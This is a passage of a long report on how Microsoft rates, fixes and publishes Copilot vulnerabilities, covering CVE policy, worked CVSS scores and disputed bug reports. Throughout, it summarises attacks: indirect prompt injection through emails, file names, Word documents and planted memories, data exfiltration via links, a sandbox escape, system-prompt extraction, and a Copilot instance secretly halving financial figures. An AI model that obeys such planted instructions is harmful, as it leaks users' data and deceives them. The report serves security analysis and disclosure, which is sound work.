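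Other bodies then add their own assessments. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted that attackers could automate EchoLeak and recorded no exploitation. The same page has an EPSS score, a statistical estimate of the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In mid-November 2026 the score was about 7%, higher than for 94% of other flaws, although Microsoft had disclosed EchoLeak 17 months earlier and runs the only copy of the service. Such estimates help administrators choose which of their own machines to update first, so they are much less useful for a service that the vendor hosts.

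### Why cloud flaws used to get no number

CVE numbers suit software that customers install. An administrator looks up the number, finds which versions have the flaw and checks whether the company's machines run one of them. If the vendor runs the only copy and has already fixed it, the administrator has nothing to check. For years, cloud providers generally published nothing in such cases.

In 2019 the CVE program added a rule that allowed a cloud flaw to get a CVE number if customers or peers had to act to resolve it. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that the company had since assigned numbers to cloud flaws when it had something specific to tell customers.

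This left researchers with little to show for some of their findings, and customers with no record of them. In 2022, TechTarget reported a complaint by Sebree, a researcher at the security company Tenable, who wrote that Microsoft had patched a flaw in its cloud without telling Tenable and that MSRC often downplayed the severity of such issues. Tenable's chief security officer, Bob Huber, wanted some convention for identifying cloud flaws but was much more concerned about transparency and disclosure.

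### The June 2024 policy

In June 2024, Lisa Olson, a senior program manager at Microsoft, announced in *Toward greater transparency* that the company would now issue CVEs for "critical cloud service vulnerabilities", even when customers didn't need to install a patch or take any other action. The policy covers Microsoft's cloud services in general, including Copilot.

Olson cited a new CVE program rule that says a CNA should publish a flaw and assign it a number if the flaw could cause significant harm, *or* if it requires "action or risk assessment" by anyone other than the CNA or the supplier. She stressed the "or" because it means a serious flaw should get a number even when customers have nothing to do.

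Microsoft promises CVE numbers for fewer flaws than should get them under the rule. Under the rule, a flaw rated only Important should still get a number if customers need to work out whether it harmed them, because they have a risk to assess. Microsoft promises a number only if the flaw is critical. Leaving such a flaw out doesn't break the rule, because "should" leaves the CNA some discretion, but this gap became the main point of dispute in the 2025 audit log case.

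The announcement didn't define "critical", but in practice the word seems to refer to MSRC severity, not the CVSS score. CVE-2026-24299 is one of the flaws rated Critical despite requiring a click, but its CVSS score is only 5.3. Microsoft tagged it as a hosted-service flaw (GCVE, 2026).

Olson accepted that some customers wouldn't want to spend time on entries that require no action. Microsoft therefore added a column to its Security Update Guide, its public catalogue of advisories, to show whether customers need to act. It also puts an "exclusively-hosted-service" tag in the CVE record so that software can filter these entries out.

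Some Copilot flaws still get a CVE number under the older practice of numbering flaws that customers have to act to fix, and they can get one without a Critical rating. The record for CVE-2026-26133 in GCVE (2026) lists versions of the Copilot app for Android, which people have to update on their phones, and it doesn't carry the hosted-service tag. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-65675 CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* is marked as requiring customer action.

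That November, another post in Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) series introduced advisories in a machine-readable format. This made the entries easier to process but didn't change the criterion, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have changed it since. An advisory it published in August 2026 still refers readers to the June 2024 post.

The Critical ratings of SearchLeak and other one-click leaks are also limited evidence of how MSRC rates such leaks in general, because under this policy similar leaks that it rated Important and fixed on its servers would normally have no CVE entry.

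### Working out EchoLeak's score of 9.3

Most entries include a CVSS score. Whoever scores the flaw chooses a value for each of eight properties, and the formula turns the choices into the score. These are Microsoft's choices for EchoLeak, with the numbers that version 3.1 of CVSS attaches to them:

| Property | Microsoft's choice | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
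| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed | Selects the formula |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | Low | 0.22 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

Scope is "changed" if a flaw in one component lets an attacker harm something under a different security authority. Integrity means data stays as its owner left it, and availability means the service keeps running.

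The first four numbers give a sub-score for how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The three kinds of loss give a combined figure, which the formula for changed scope then converts into an impact sub-score:

Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717

For a flaw with changed scope, the score is 1.08 times the sum of the two sub-scores, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

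Score = 1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.29, which rounds up to **9.3**

Now suppose the victim had to click a link. The number for user interaction falls from 0.85 to 0.62, and nothing else changes:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

Score = 1.08 × (2.835 + 4.717) = 8.16, which rounds up to **8.2**

Requiring a click would lower EchoLeak's CVSS score by 1.1 points, which would move it from Critical (9.0 and above) to High (7.0 to 8.9) on CVSS's own severity scale. It would also drop one level on MSRC's AI bug bar, from Critical to Important.

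The US National Vulnerability Database scored EchoLeak at 7.5. Its analysts agreed with Microsoft about how easy the attack was, but they recorded unchanged scope and no loss of integrity. Had they recorded changed scope but kept their other ratings, the score would have been 8.6, a difference as large as the one the click makes.

This judgement is hard to make about Copilot. One analyst might regard the assistant and the mailbox as parts of the same service, while another might say that a flaw in the assistant exposed a separate store of mail. Microsoft doesn't seem to have settled on an answer. EchoLeak would have scored 8.2 if it had needed a click, but Microsoft gave 6.5 to SearchLeak, a one-click leak from the same product. The formula gives 6.5 for an easy one-click leak with unchanged scope and no loss of integrity. Both calculations include the click, so the 1.7-point gap comes from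 how Microsoft described the damage.

### Why a Critical flaw can have a medium score

CVSS and MSRC severity often disagree because they treat data leaks differently. In the CVSS formula, a leak that alters nothing and interrupts nothing can't score more than 7.5 with unchanged scope, or 8.6 with changed scope. Such a leak can't reach 9.0 even if the attacker steals a company's entire mail archive without a click. EchoLeak scored that high only because Microsoft also recorded a small loss of integrity. Under the AI bug bar, stealing another user's data without a click is Critical by itself.

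The same arithmetic explains the low score of CVE-2026-24299. The vector in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) records a high loss of confidentiality and no other damage. Changing attack complexity from low to high reduces the score from 6.5 to 5.3. MSRC's Critical rating reflects a view of the harm that the formula cannot represent.

Sources also label a flaw in Copilot Chat in the Edge browser differently. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-47644* (2026) gives Microsoft's rating as Critical, while Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-47644* lists the flaw as Medium, with a score of 6.5 and user interaction required. Both labels can be right, because Critical is MSRC's severity rating and Medium is the CVSS label for a score of 6.5.

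A flaw that requires a click can still score high. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24307* records a Microsoft 365 Copilot leak with a score of 9.3, even though the victim has to interact. The formula gives that score if, for example, scope is changed and confidentiality and integrity losses are both high.

A company that ignores every entry with a CVSS score below 7 would miss SearchLeak and CVE-2026-24299. Filtering by MSRC severity makes more sense for hosted services, although nearly every hosted entry is rated Critical, so the rating won't help much to tell them apart.

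### Four attacks and their entries

The table lists the audit log flaw and four other cases from 2025 and 2026. They show that similar findings can appear in the public record in quite different ways.

| Case | Product | Reported | Fixed | MSRC severity | CVSS | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log flaw | Microsoft 365 Copilot | July 4, 2025 | August 17, 2025 | Important | None | None |
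| Reprompt | Consumer Copilot | August 31, 2025 | January 13, 2026 | Not published | None known | None known |
| Rehberger's findings | Microsoft 365 Copilot and consumer Copilot | 2025 | Probably by March 19, 2026 | Critical | 5.3 | CVE-2026-24299 |
| CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 | Critical | 8.8 | CVE-2026-24301 |
| ChatMate | Azure Kubernetes Service, reached through Copilot | February 10, 2026 | Mid-April 2026 | Critical | 8.8 | CVE-2026-32193 |

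**Reprompt.** Varonis, which later found SearchLeak, discovered that one click on a genuine Microsoft link could let an attacker take personal data from consumer Copilot. The victim didn't have to interact with Copilot at all, according to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026). Microsoft took 135 days to fix the flaw, going by the dates in BeyondMachines' *Reprompt the one click attack stealing Microsoft Copilot data*, and released the fix on the day of its monthly security updates. TechRepublic later reported on the flaw in *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

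Microsoft doesn't appear to have ever assigned Reprompt a CVE number. BeyondMachines calls the flaw critical, but that may be the site's own description rather than MSRC's rating. The missing number fits the 2024 policy if MSRC followed the AI bug bar and rated the one-click leak Important, but if MSRC rated it Critical, Microsoft should have published an entry.

The same company then reported **CoSnitch**, another one-click leak in the same product, and this one received a CVE number. According to Breached.company (2026), CoSnitch could expose a victim's Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar if they were connected to Copilot. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft took about eight months to fix it.

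The connected accounts could hold far more than a person's Copilot chats, which may explain why MSRC rated CoSnitch Critical but doesn't explain its score of 8.8. Microsoft's advisory describes the impact as information disclosure, but the vector also records a high loss of integrity and availability, as if the attacker could alter anything and shut the service down. Without those two entries, the score would be 6.5, the same as SearchLeak's. Either the flaw allowed more than information disclosure, or Microsoft scored two similar leaks by different standards.

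The advisory also credits Lior Adar of Varonis, Spandan Pokhrel, and Anshuman Goel of Microsoft. Such credit is one reason researchers care about CVE numbers. The shared credit may also mean that several people found the flaw independently, which matters for the bounty because Microsoft pays the first eligible reporter.

Johann Rehberger reported several flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot and consumer Copilot in 2025. Some let an attacker extract data, and one attack persisted through the assistant's memory. His Embrace The Red blog post, *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, lists a single number for the findings, CVE-2026-24299. The public record names only Microsoft 365 Copilot as affected, so someone looking for entries about consumer Copilot wouldn't find this one.

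The entry for ChatMate is even harder to connect with Copilot. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes an attack that began when a victim gave Copilot a malicious document. The attacker could then send prompts to the victim's assistant, which had the victim's access to company data, and read its answers. The researcher, Ori Lahav, recorded his demonstration after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, so he simulated the connection to the attacker. He says everything else was real.

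Lahav counted five issues in four Microsoft products. His timeline includes a CVE number for only one part of the attack, the escape from the isolated environment where Copilot runs code. That flaw was in shared cloud infrastructure, and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193* lists the affected product as Azure Kubernetes Service, which runs customers' applications. That listing makes sense for the service's customers, because the flaw affected them too. But a company whose Copilot an attacker might have controlled has no reason to read advisories about Kubernetes.

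The vector describes the infrastructure flaw too. It lists the attack vector as local and user interaction as none, but the attack on Copilot was remote and needed the victim to hand over a document. The score therefore doesn't measure the danger of that attack to Copilot users.

ChatMate has also been given two severity labels. Lahav's announcement, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47061* (2026), calls the CVE Critical, while his employer's article calls it High. Critical matches Microsoft's severity in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-32193* (2026), and High is the label for a score of 8.8. Microsoft paid him $48,000, well above the usual Copilot maximum of $30,000, so the award probably came from a different program, such as the one for Azure.

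### The missing audit log entries

The audit log case is the clearest example of a flaw that Microsoft fixed but chose not to announce. An organisation's audit log records who opened which files and when. If an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file, the log should record that Copilot read it for her. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Copilot sometimes returned a summary without leaving that record, and that a user could make this happen just by asking.

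According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman found the flaw by accident when he was testing a feature that relied on the log and noticed that entries were missing. This suggests that ordinary employees had been causing gaps unintentionally.

Accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Korman describes the log as empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says information was missing from the records for files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document service. If a record of the conversation survived without the file's name, an investigator could still see when someone had used Copilot, but not what Copilot had read.

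Korman reported the flaw on July 4, 2025. Three days later MSRC changed the status to "reproducing". When he went back on July 10 to collect more evidence, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although the case hadn't reached the stage where Microsoft is supposed to develop a fix. He asked MSRC what was going on. MSRC moved the case to "develop" without answering, and he concluded that the portal's statuses didn't reflect the actual work.

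On August 2 MSRC told Korman that the full fix would arrive on August 17 and that he could publish the next day. He asked when it would issue a CVE number. MSRC replied that it gives numbers to fixes that require customers to act, and that it would update Copilot automatically. Microsoft had followed that rule for CVE numbers before June 2024, and Korman sent back a link to the newer policy. MSRC then gave a different reason, which was that it had rated the flaw Important, not Critical. Korman hadn't known that MSRC had rated it. He agrees that the second reason fits the policy, though he thinks the policy is wrong.

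On a call on August 14, Microsoft told Korman it had no plans to disclose the flaw to customers. He published his account after the agreed date. The Register covered it on August 21, and Briefly's *Microsoft mum about M365 Copilot on-demand security bypass* carries an extract. The article relied largely on Korman's post, so it doesn't independently confirm how many logs had gaps.

Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier. The heise online article *AI assistant* reported that Microsoft had known about the problem for months and had concealed it. "Concealed" is too strong for the period after Korman's report, because Microsoft gave him a date from which he could publish. But if Bargury's disclosure described the same flaw, as Korman believes, Microsoft left it in place for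 about a year, and the logs may have been unreliable for at least that long.

### Whether customers needed to know

The Important rating is defensible. The flaw let employees read files without leaving a trace, but only files they could already open, because Copilot reads files with the user's permissions. That is less serious than EchoLeak, which let a stranger outside the company take its data.

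However, severity is a poor guide to whether customers need to know about a flaw. Fixing a leak like EchoLeak stops the attack, but fixing the audit log only made new entries reliable. It didn't fill the gaps in older logs, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Microsoft restored the missing entries. A company might consult its 2025 logs years later to find out what a departing employee took or to answer a question in court. If it doesn't know about the gaps, it may treat a missing entry as evidence that nobody opened the file.

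Korman's other example is a hospital or insurer under HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. It may depend on Microsoft's log to satisfy some of the law's safeguards. It can't install a patch for Copilot, but it can look for other evidence of who opened a file, or at least stop relying on the log for the affected months. The CVE program recommends a number for this kind of "risk assessment", and customers' need to do it is why Korman objects to a blanket rule based on severity.

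The lack of known harm to customers would be a weak defence for Microsoft, because a company would look in the log for evidence that someone had misused Copilot, and the flaw removed that evidence. The OECD's database of AI incidents also mentions no specific harm in its entry *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), but it still classes the case as an incident because of the risk.

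A better argument for Microsoft is that too many notices would make the useful ones harder to find. GCVE counts more than 4,900 records from Microsoft in 180 days. An entry for every Important flaw in every cloud service would add to them, and most of the new entries would require no action from customers. But customers can already hide such entries with a filter that Microsoft introduced to address this objection.

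Once Microsoft has fixed a cloud service on its own servers, no customer is still running the old version, so the usual argument for keeping quiet also doesn't apply. That argument is about installed software, where publishing the details can help attackers against customers who haven't updated yet.

Some customers would benefit from CVE entries about ordinary leaks too. Security Point Break (2026), writing about eight cloud CVEs that Microsoft published in May 2026, argues that customers are still responsible for their configuration and data exposure after Microsoft has repaired the platform. With Copilot, the damage from the next leak depends partly on how many files each employee can open. A series of Copilot CVEs gives administrators a reason to tighten those permissions, even though none of the entries requires it.

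A CVE number alone wouldn't have helped Korman's hypothetical hospital much. In its CoSnitch advisory, Microsoft tells users they don't need to do anything, and EchoLeak's public record doesn't include when the exposure began. From a similar entry for the audit log flaw, customers might have learned only that Copilot had a logging vulnerability and that Microsoft had fixed it. They needed to know which months and which kinds of file the gap affected, and whether they could identify the incomplete records. Microsoft could have sent that information directly to administrators without assigning a CVE number.

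Microsoft's decision not to assign a CVE number was therefore consistent with its policy, and less harmful than its decision to send no notice. Currently, a researcher whose finding is rated Important and needs no customer action should expect her own article to be the only public account of it. She can make it more useful by asking MSRC when the flaw was introduced and when the fix reached all customers, and publishing both dates if MSRC provides them.

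## Reports Microsoft declines and the "by design" dispute

Microsoft accepted the audit log report and fixed the flaw, so the dispute there was about telling customers. Other researchers complain that Microsoft turned down their reports. They often don't distinguish between MSRC deciding that a finding isn't a vulnerability and Microsoft declining to pay for it. People use the phrase "by design" for both.

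### The grounds for refusal

On its bounty pages, Microsoft lists most of its exclusions together as "common low-severity or out-of-scope issues", which makes them easy to confuse.

| Ground | Microsoft's wording | What Microsoft refuses |
|---|---|---|
| No security boundary crossed | The flaw must "violate the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature" | A security update |
| Harm only to the reporter | No "security impact on users other than the attacker" | An award, and in effect a severity rating |
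| User configuration or unlikely action | "Vulnerabilities requiring extensive or unlikely user actions" | An award |
| Insecure agent built by a customer | "Vulnerabilities in a user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation" | An award |
| Known pattern | "Vulnerability patterns or categories for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations" | An award |
| Product outside the bounty | The report "may still qualify for an award under the Standard Award Policy" | An award from that program |

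The first row comes from Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows, and the row on agents comes from its rules for the 2026 Microsoft 365 Copilot event. The other wording comes from its rules for consumer Copilot.

Most of these grounds rule out only a bounty. In its rules on unlikely actions and customers' agents, Microsoft calls the findings "vulnerabilities", and its search for broad mitigations implies that it sees a problem to mitigate. Microsoft fixed the flaw in Adam Logue's Mermaid diagram report but didn't pay for it on the last ground, because it had no bounty for the product.

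A report faces a more serious objection when the injection harms only the reporter. The bounty rule only denies an award, but Microsoft's AI bug bar reserves severity ratings for injections that harm "another user", so the finding gets no rating either. Microsoft also puts system prompt leaks out of scope, whatever the prompt contains.

Microsoft used the boundary test before Copilot existed. A security boundary separates parts of a system that trust each other to different degrees, such as two users' accounts. According to Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, MSRC asked whether each problem it could reproduce met the definition of a vulnerability and whether it broke the product's "security boundary". The answers determined whether Microsoft would issue a security bulletin. Under the current Windows criteria, MSRC asks first about the boundary or security feature and then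 whether the flaw is severe enough to fix.

In both documents, a problem can be a vulnerability without crossing a security boundary. Microsoft wrote the current criteria for Windows. The AI bug bar doesn't mention security boundaries, but MSRC still refers to them when it explains why it declined a report about Copilot.

When MSRC declines a report, the researcher should ask why. If Microsoft is already working on the whole attack pattern, for example, a better demonstration probably won't earn her an award.

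### John Russell's four findings

In early January 2026, the security engineer John Russell wrote that Microsoft had dismissed four vulnerabilities he found in Copilot. BleepingComputer covered the dispute on January 6, and Mynavi News summarised that coverage in *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026).

Russell had made Copilot reveal its system prompt through both direct and indirect prompt injection, according to TecnetOne's company blog. He had also got around file type restrictions by encoding a forbidden file as text, and had run commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

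Microsoft replied that it had assessed his cases as out of scope under its published criteria. It said a case can be out of scope because the finding crosses no security boundary, affects only the reporter's own environment, or reveals only low-privileged information, which doesn't count as a vulnerability. In the statement that Mynavi News quotes, Microsoft doesn't say which reasons apply to which findings.

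HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026) gives Microsoft's answer as "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". This is a firmer refusal than "out of scope", but the site cites no source for the wording.

The four findings look different when judged by harm to another user.

Russell obtained the system prompt by direct injection, a case the published rule covers exactly. He typed the request and read the answer himself, and the prompt belongs to Microsoft, so he obtained no other user's data.

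**The system prompt, by indirect injection.** The instructions were in outside material that Copilot read, so a stranger's text could have taken effect in a victim's session. This is the most promising of the four, but as reported it showed only influence over the output, and the information revealed was not something Microsoft protects. If Russell had shown the same injection sending the victim's own email to an outsider, he would have had an Important or Critical finding.

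Russell got around Copilot's file-type restriction by converting a forbidden file to text, uploading the text and having Copilot reconstruct the file. He did this in his own session, so there is no obvious victim. Whether the bypass matters depends on why the restriction exists. If Microsoft blocks certain files only because Copilot handles them badly, getting around the block is harmless. If the block protects Microsoft's servers from malicious files, or stops employees from uploading material their employer has forbidden, then Microsoft or the employer was relying on it. TecnetOne writes that Copilot restricts file types for security reasons but doesn't name the danger.

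This finding drew the most attention. Another researcher agreed that it was a vulnerability, while a critic of Russell's list said the problems amounted to insufficient input validation. Microsoft's consumer award table lists "Improper Input Validation" as one of its 14 types, so that description wouldn't disqualify them. But Russell would still have needed a severity of Moderate or higher, which requires an impact beyond the bypass.

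**Commands in the sandbox.** Running commands in Copilot's sandbox, its isolated environment for code, does not by itself affect anything beyond the user's own temporary workspace. To show harm, the user would have to escape the sandbox or reach another customer's files from inside it. He would also have to show that the commands really ran, since Microsoft excludes cases where the model only simulates running code.

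Microsoft's refusals therefore fit its published rules, with some doubt about the file restriction.

Russell disagreed with people who said that these were just limitations of language models. He had tried the same methods on Anthropic's Claude, which refused them. He argued that since another assistant can refuse, Copilot's behaviour is a failure of validation that Microsoft could fix.

The comparison suggests that Microsoft could have made it harder for these particular requests to succeed, but it is weaker evidence about whether Copilot had a vulnerability. A model that refuses one phrasing may accept the next, so its refusal isn't a dependable barrier in either product. The behaviour can also change when the vendor changes the model. HackingPassion reports that Microsoft enabled Claude models by default in Copilot for most business customers on January 7, one day after the BleepingComputer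 article. If Russell's results depended on the model, some customers' assistants might have started refusing his requests that week without Microsoft fixing anything.

### The file name in GitHub Copilot Chat

A report from Tenable is harder for Microsoft to dismiss under the same test, because the attack affects someone other than the attacker. It concerned GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant that Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub offers inside the code editor Visual Studio Code.

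Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* explains that the assistant receives a list of the files in the open folder with the user's request, so an attacker can put an instruction in a file's name. If a developer downloads a project containing that file and asks the assistant anything, the assistant may follow the instruction. In the demonstration, it ran a program from the folder that sent the contents of another file to an outside server.

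The attack didn't work every time, and the developer had to approve some of the assistant's actions. An attacker could plant fewer files, but the developer would then have to approve more actions. Tenable argued that people using the assistant's more autonomous "agent" mode may approve actions quickly without understanding them, and that running a setup program is normal in many projects.

Tenable first contacted GitHub on July 9, 2025. GitHub accepts reports only through the HackerOne platform, which Tenable said it couldn't use. By August 6, Copilot Chat had become open source, with instructions to report flaws to MSRC, and Tenable did so that day. MSRC declined the report 58 days later, on October 3. For 35 of those days, MSRC was waiting for a video from Tenable, partly because Tenable didn't see MSRC's requests in the portal until September.

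MSRC wrote that it didn't consider the finding a security vulnerability, because the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust. This Visual Studio Code feature asks users whether they trust whoever wrote the files in a folder, and limits what the editor will run until they agree. The refusal is strictly a "by design" one, because MSRC denied that the finding was a vulnerability rather than ruling on payment.

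If the victim's approval of an action counts as a click, the AI bug bar supports a rating of Important instead. MSRC could reach a different result only by treating the developer's decision to trust the folder as permission for what followed.

That argument has some merit, because a developer who trusts a malicious project may run its code anyway, in which case the attacker doesn't need Copilot. But trusting a project enough to open it and work on it is different from letting the assistant follow instructions in a file name. The developer presumably still expects to choose when a program runs. In Tenable's demonstration, she only had to say hello to the assistant to start the attack, and the remaining protection was an approval box that she might click through.

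Testing the attack in a folder that the user had not marked as trusted would help settle the dispute. If it worked there too, Microsoft couldn't use Workspace Trust to justify its refusal. Tenable's advisory doesn't describe such a test.

After the refusal, Tenable reproduced the attack again on October 20 and told Microsoft, which replied two days later that it was passing the data to its engineers. The advisory still states that no fix will come.

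### Agents that customers build

Two months later, Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) described an attack on an agent made with Copilot Studio. The attack is a useful test of the rule that excludes customers' insecure agents. Tenable presents it as a warning to businesses and mentions no report to MSRC, so this isn't a case that Microsoft declined.

Tenable built an AI travel agent that could create, look up and change bookings in a SharePoint file of invented customers and credit card numbers. Although Tenable gave the agent restrictive instructions, a tester obtained other customers' card details by asking for their reservation numbers, and changed the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

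If the customers had been real, the harm to others would have been obvious. But the exclusion depends on who made the mistake, and here it was mostly Tenable, which made it deliberately. The agent could look up any reservation without checking who was asking, and its permission to edit bookings let it change the price. Tenable had tried to prevent misuse with instructions to a language model when it should have limited what the agent could access. Its article recommends limiting that access, which customers can do without any change by Microsoft.

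Tenable chose a Copilot Studio action called "get item" because it expected the agent to retrieve one record at a time, but the agent used the action repeatedly and returned several records in one answer. Someone building an agent could easily make the same mistake, particularly as Copilot Studio is meant for employees with no software training. But a strict limit of one record per answer wouldn't have protected the customers, because the tester could have asked for the records one by one.

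In July 2025, Zenity demonstrated an attack for which the exclusion is harder to justify. It replicated a "flagship example" of Copilot Studio, an agent built by the consulting firm McKinsey. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that Zenity emailed an injection to the replica and received a reply containing customer data. The site is generally suspicious of security companies' reports because so many exaggerate, but it found this one sobering.

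In this attack, an outsider only had to write to an address meant for mail from outsiders. A company that copies a showcase design can fairly say it isn't entirely responsible for any insecurity in it. Microsoft could still answer that the agent shouldn't have been able to send customer records to a stranger without someone's approval, which is also a matter of design. The rule doesn't define "insecure design", so a reporter would have to show that the agent followed Microsoft's guidance and that the attack still worked.

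### Demonstrated harm and failed controls

Microsoft defends its refusals by arguing that severity ratings should reflect demonstrated harm. If Copilot does something for a user that his own permissions already allow him to do, no attacker has gained anything. Almost any text can influence a language model, so if every influence counted, MSRC would have an almost unlimited number of vulnerabilities and little idea which to fix first. Mynavi News adds that even Microsoft has a limited number of developers and can't respond to every problem researchers raise.

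The researchers reply that a restriction exists for a reason, so a way around it shows that a control has failed, even if no one has been harmed yet. They also argue that attackers combine weaknesses, so one that MSRC declines may later be part of a serious attack.

Microsoft accepts the first reply in some of its own rules and decisions. Under the Windows criteria, a flaw passes the first question if it violates the intent of a "security feature", even if the attacker crosses no boundary. Microsoft has published CVE-2026-65675 as a security feature bypass in a product it calls CoPilot Chat. It also rated the audit log flaw Important, although employees could read only files they were already allowed to open.

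So the argument that users may use their own permissions can't decide every case, and it helps to ask who relies on the restriction. Employers and regulators rely on an audit log, but nobody should rely on a system prompt staying secret, as OWASP also advises. Russell's file-type restriction falls between these two cases, and Microsoft could have ended much of that dispute by explaining what the restriction is for.

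If a Windows flaw doesn't justify an immediate security update, Microsoft can consider fixing it in the next version, so a refusal may only be a delay. Microsoft changes Copilot continuously, though, so an engineer might fix a declined finding the following week or never.

### Weaknesses that turned up in later attacks

The researchers' second reply is a prediction, and a July 2024 report comes closest to testing it directly. Zenity Labs' *Outsmarting Copilot* describes a way around a filter meant to stop Microsoft 365 Copilot from displaying links to outside sites. Copilot showed a notice that it had removed the link to protect the user's privacy, but clicking the notice opened the outside address. In another test, the link also carried text from earlier in the chat.

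Zenity reported this as a security feature bypass on July 1, 2024. On August 14 it received an answer it called disappointing, and its article mentions no fix. The researchers demonstrated the bypass in their own chat, usually with at least three messages, so the finding was weak when judged by demonstrated harm. Zenity warned that someone could combine the bypass with an indirect injection to steal data.

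Others soon built attacks that showed Zenity was right about what a displayed link could do in a larger attack. The first version of EchoLeak, which Microsoft disclosed in June 2025, sent the victim's data out through a link that Copilot displayed. Logue's attack that August used a link inside a diagram. The published accounts don't show that either attack used Zenity's particular bypass, which Microsoft may have closed by then.

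This should carry some weight with Microsoft, because its defence against prompt injection depends on blocking the ways data can leave. By that reasoning, a report of a new way to get data out deserves attention before anyone has shown it being used to steal data.

ChatMate is a similar test of Russell's sandbox finding. Ori Lahav of Rubrik Zero Labs reported it to Microsoft in February 2026, about five weeks after the dispute over Russell's report became public. Running code in Copilot's sandbox was one step in escaping it.

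Microsoft's two decisions were consistent. It gave no rating for running commands inside the sandbox, but it did rate the escape, which evidently required Lahav to use a separate flaw in Azure.

Still, Lahav's own explanation partly supports Russell. At a briefing in Tokyo in November, Lahav said that the sandbox had exposed more to attack than its purpose required, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine it ran on did. A report that a user can run unexpected commands inside a sandbox is a reason to check what those commands can reach, even if the report doesn't merit a severity rating.

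A planted memory can also be part of a more serious problem. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists one as the third part of CoSnitch, which Microsoft rated Critical. The audit log gap differs because, by Pistachio's account, Microsoft did not act on a known problem until someone reported it again.

In these cases, weaknesses that researchers complain about, such as a displayed link or a sandbox with too much access, were part of attacks that Microsoft considered serious. None of the cases proves that Microsoft declined a specific flaw that an attacker then used against a customer. MSRC could take account of such weaknesses without rating every one Critical. For example, it could keep a declined report on file and credit the researcher if a later attack depends on the same weakness.

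### The Word document that Microsoft couldn't fully fix

A 2026 case tests the exclusion for patterns awaiting a broad mitigation. The Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot falsify a report and copy the same instructions into the new file. In his demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure and didn't mention this or the copied instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026).

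The new file could then affect the next report someone drafted from it, even after the original document was gone. The attack spreads only when a user drafts or edits something with Copilot while an infected file is among its sources, but the user doesn't have to choose that file. In one test, Copilot searched the user's OneDrive, found the malicious document outside the folder with the other sources and used it.

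Read literally, the AI bug bar gives no severity rating to either the halved figures or the false account number in the invoice example, even though a company that publishes half its real revenue has a serious problem.

Microsoft worked on the problem anyway. Måløy reported the attack on March 6, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on March 31. In early April it released a new version of the editing feature that blocked his original wording. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that a reworded version got through and that MSRC opened a second case a day after he reported it. On July 14 Microsoft moved the feature to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy got the attack working on the even newer GPT-5.6 with modified instructions.

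He published on July 28, after 144 days instead of the usual 90, and withheld his exact wording. The attack still worked that day. The Hacker News searched for a CVE number or a separate Microsoft advisory on the finding and found neither.

The case supports Microsoft's reason for excluding known patterns. If Microsoft paid for each new wording, Måløy could have claimed three awards for much the same flaw, and other researchers could have added dozens of variations. It makes more sense to pay for the first report and then work on the underlying cause. However, the rule sets no time limit on "actively investigating" and doesn't list the patterns it covers, so a researcher can't check in advance whether it excludes hers. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether Microsoft paid Måløy.

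Microsoft evidently tries to fix some problems that have no severity rating in its table, as two of Måløy's other findings also suggest. It fixed a flaw that let a web page plant a lasting memory in Copilot when someone used a "Summarise with Copilot" button. It also assigned CVE-2026-55145 to three ways in which an outside email could manipulate Copilot in Outlook. One inserted internal material into replies to the attacker, which is an ordinary leak. The others changed the calendar times in a daily summary and made Copilot report a cyberattack that hadn't happened. Those were false answers, and they might not have received a CVE number if he had reported them alone. Customers also had to turn on a setting in Exchange Online to get the fix, which would by itself be a reason for Microsoft to publish an entry.

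### Other AI companies

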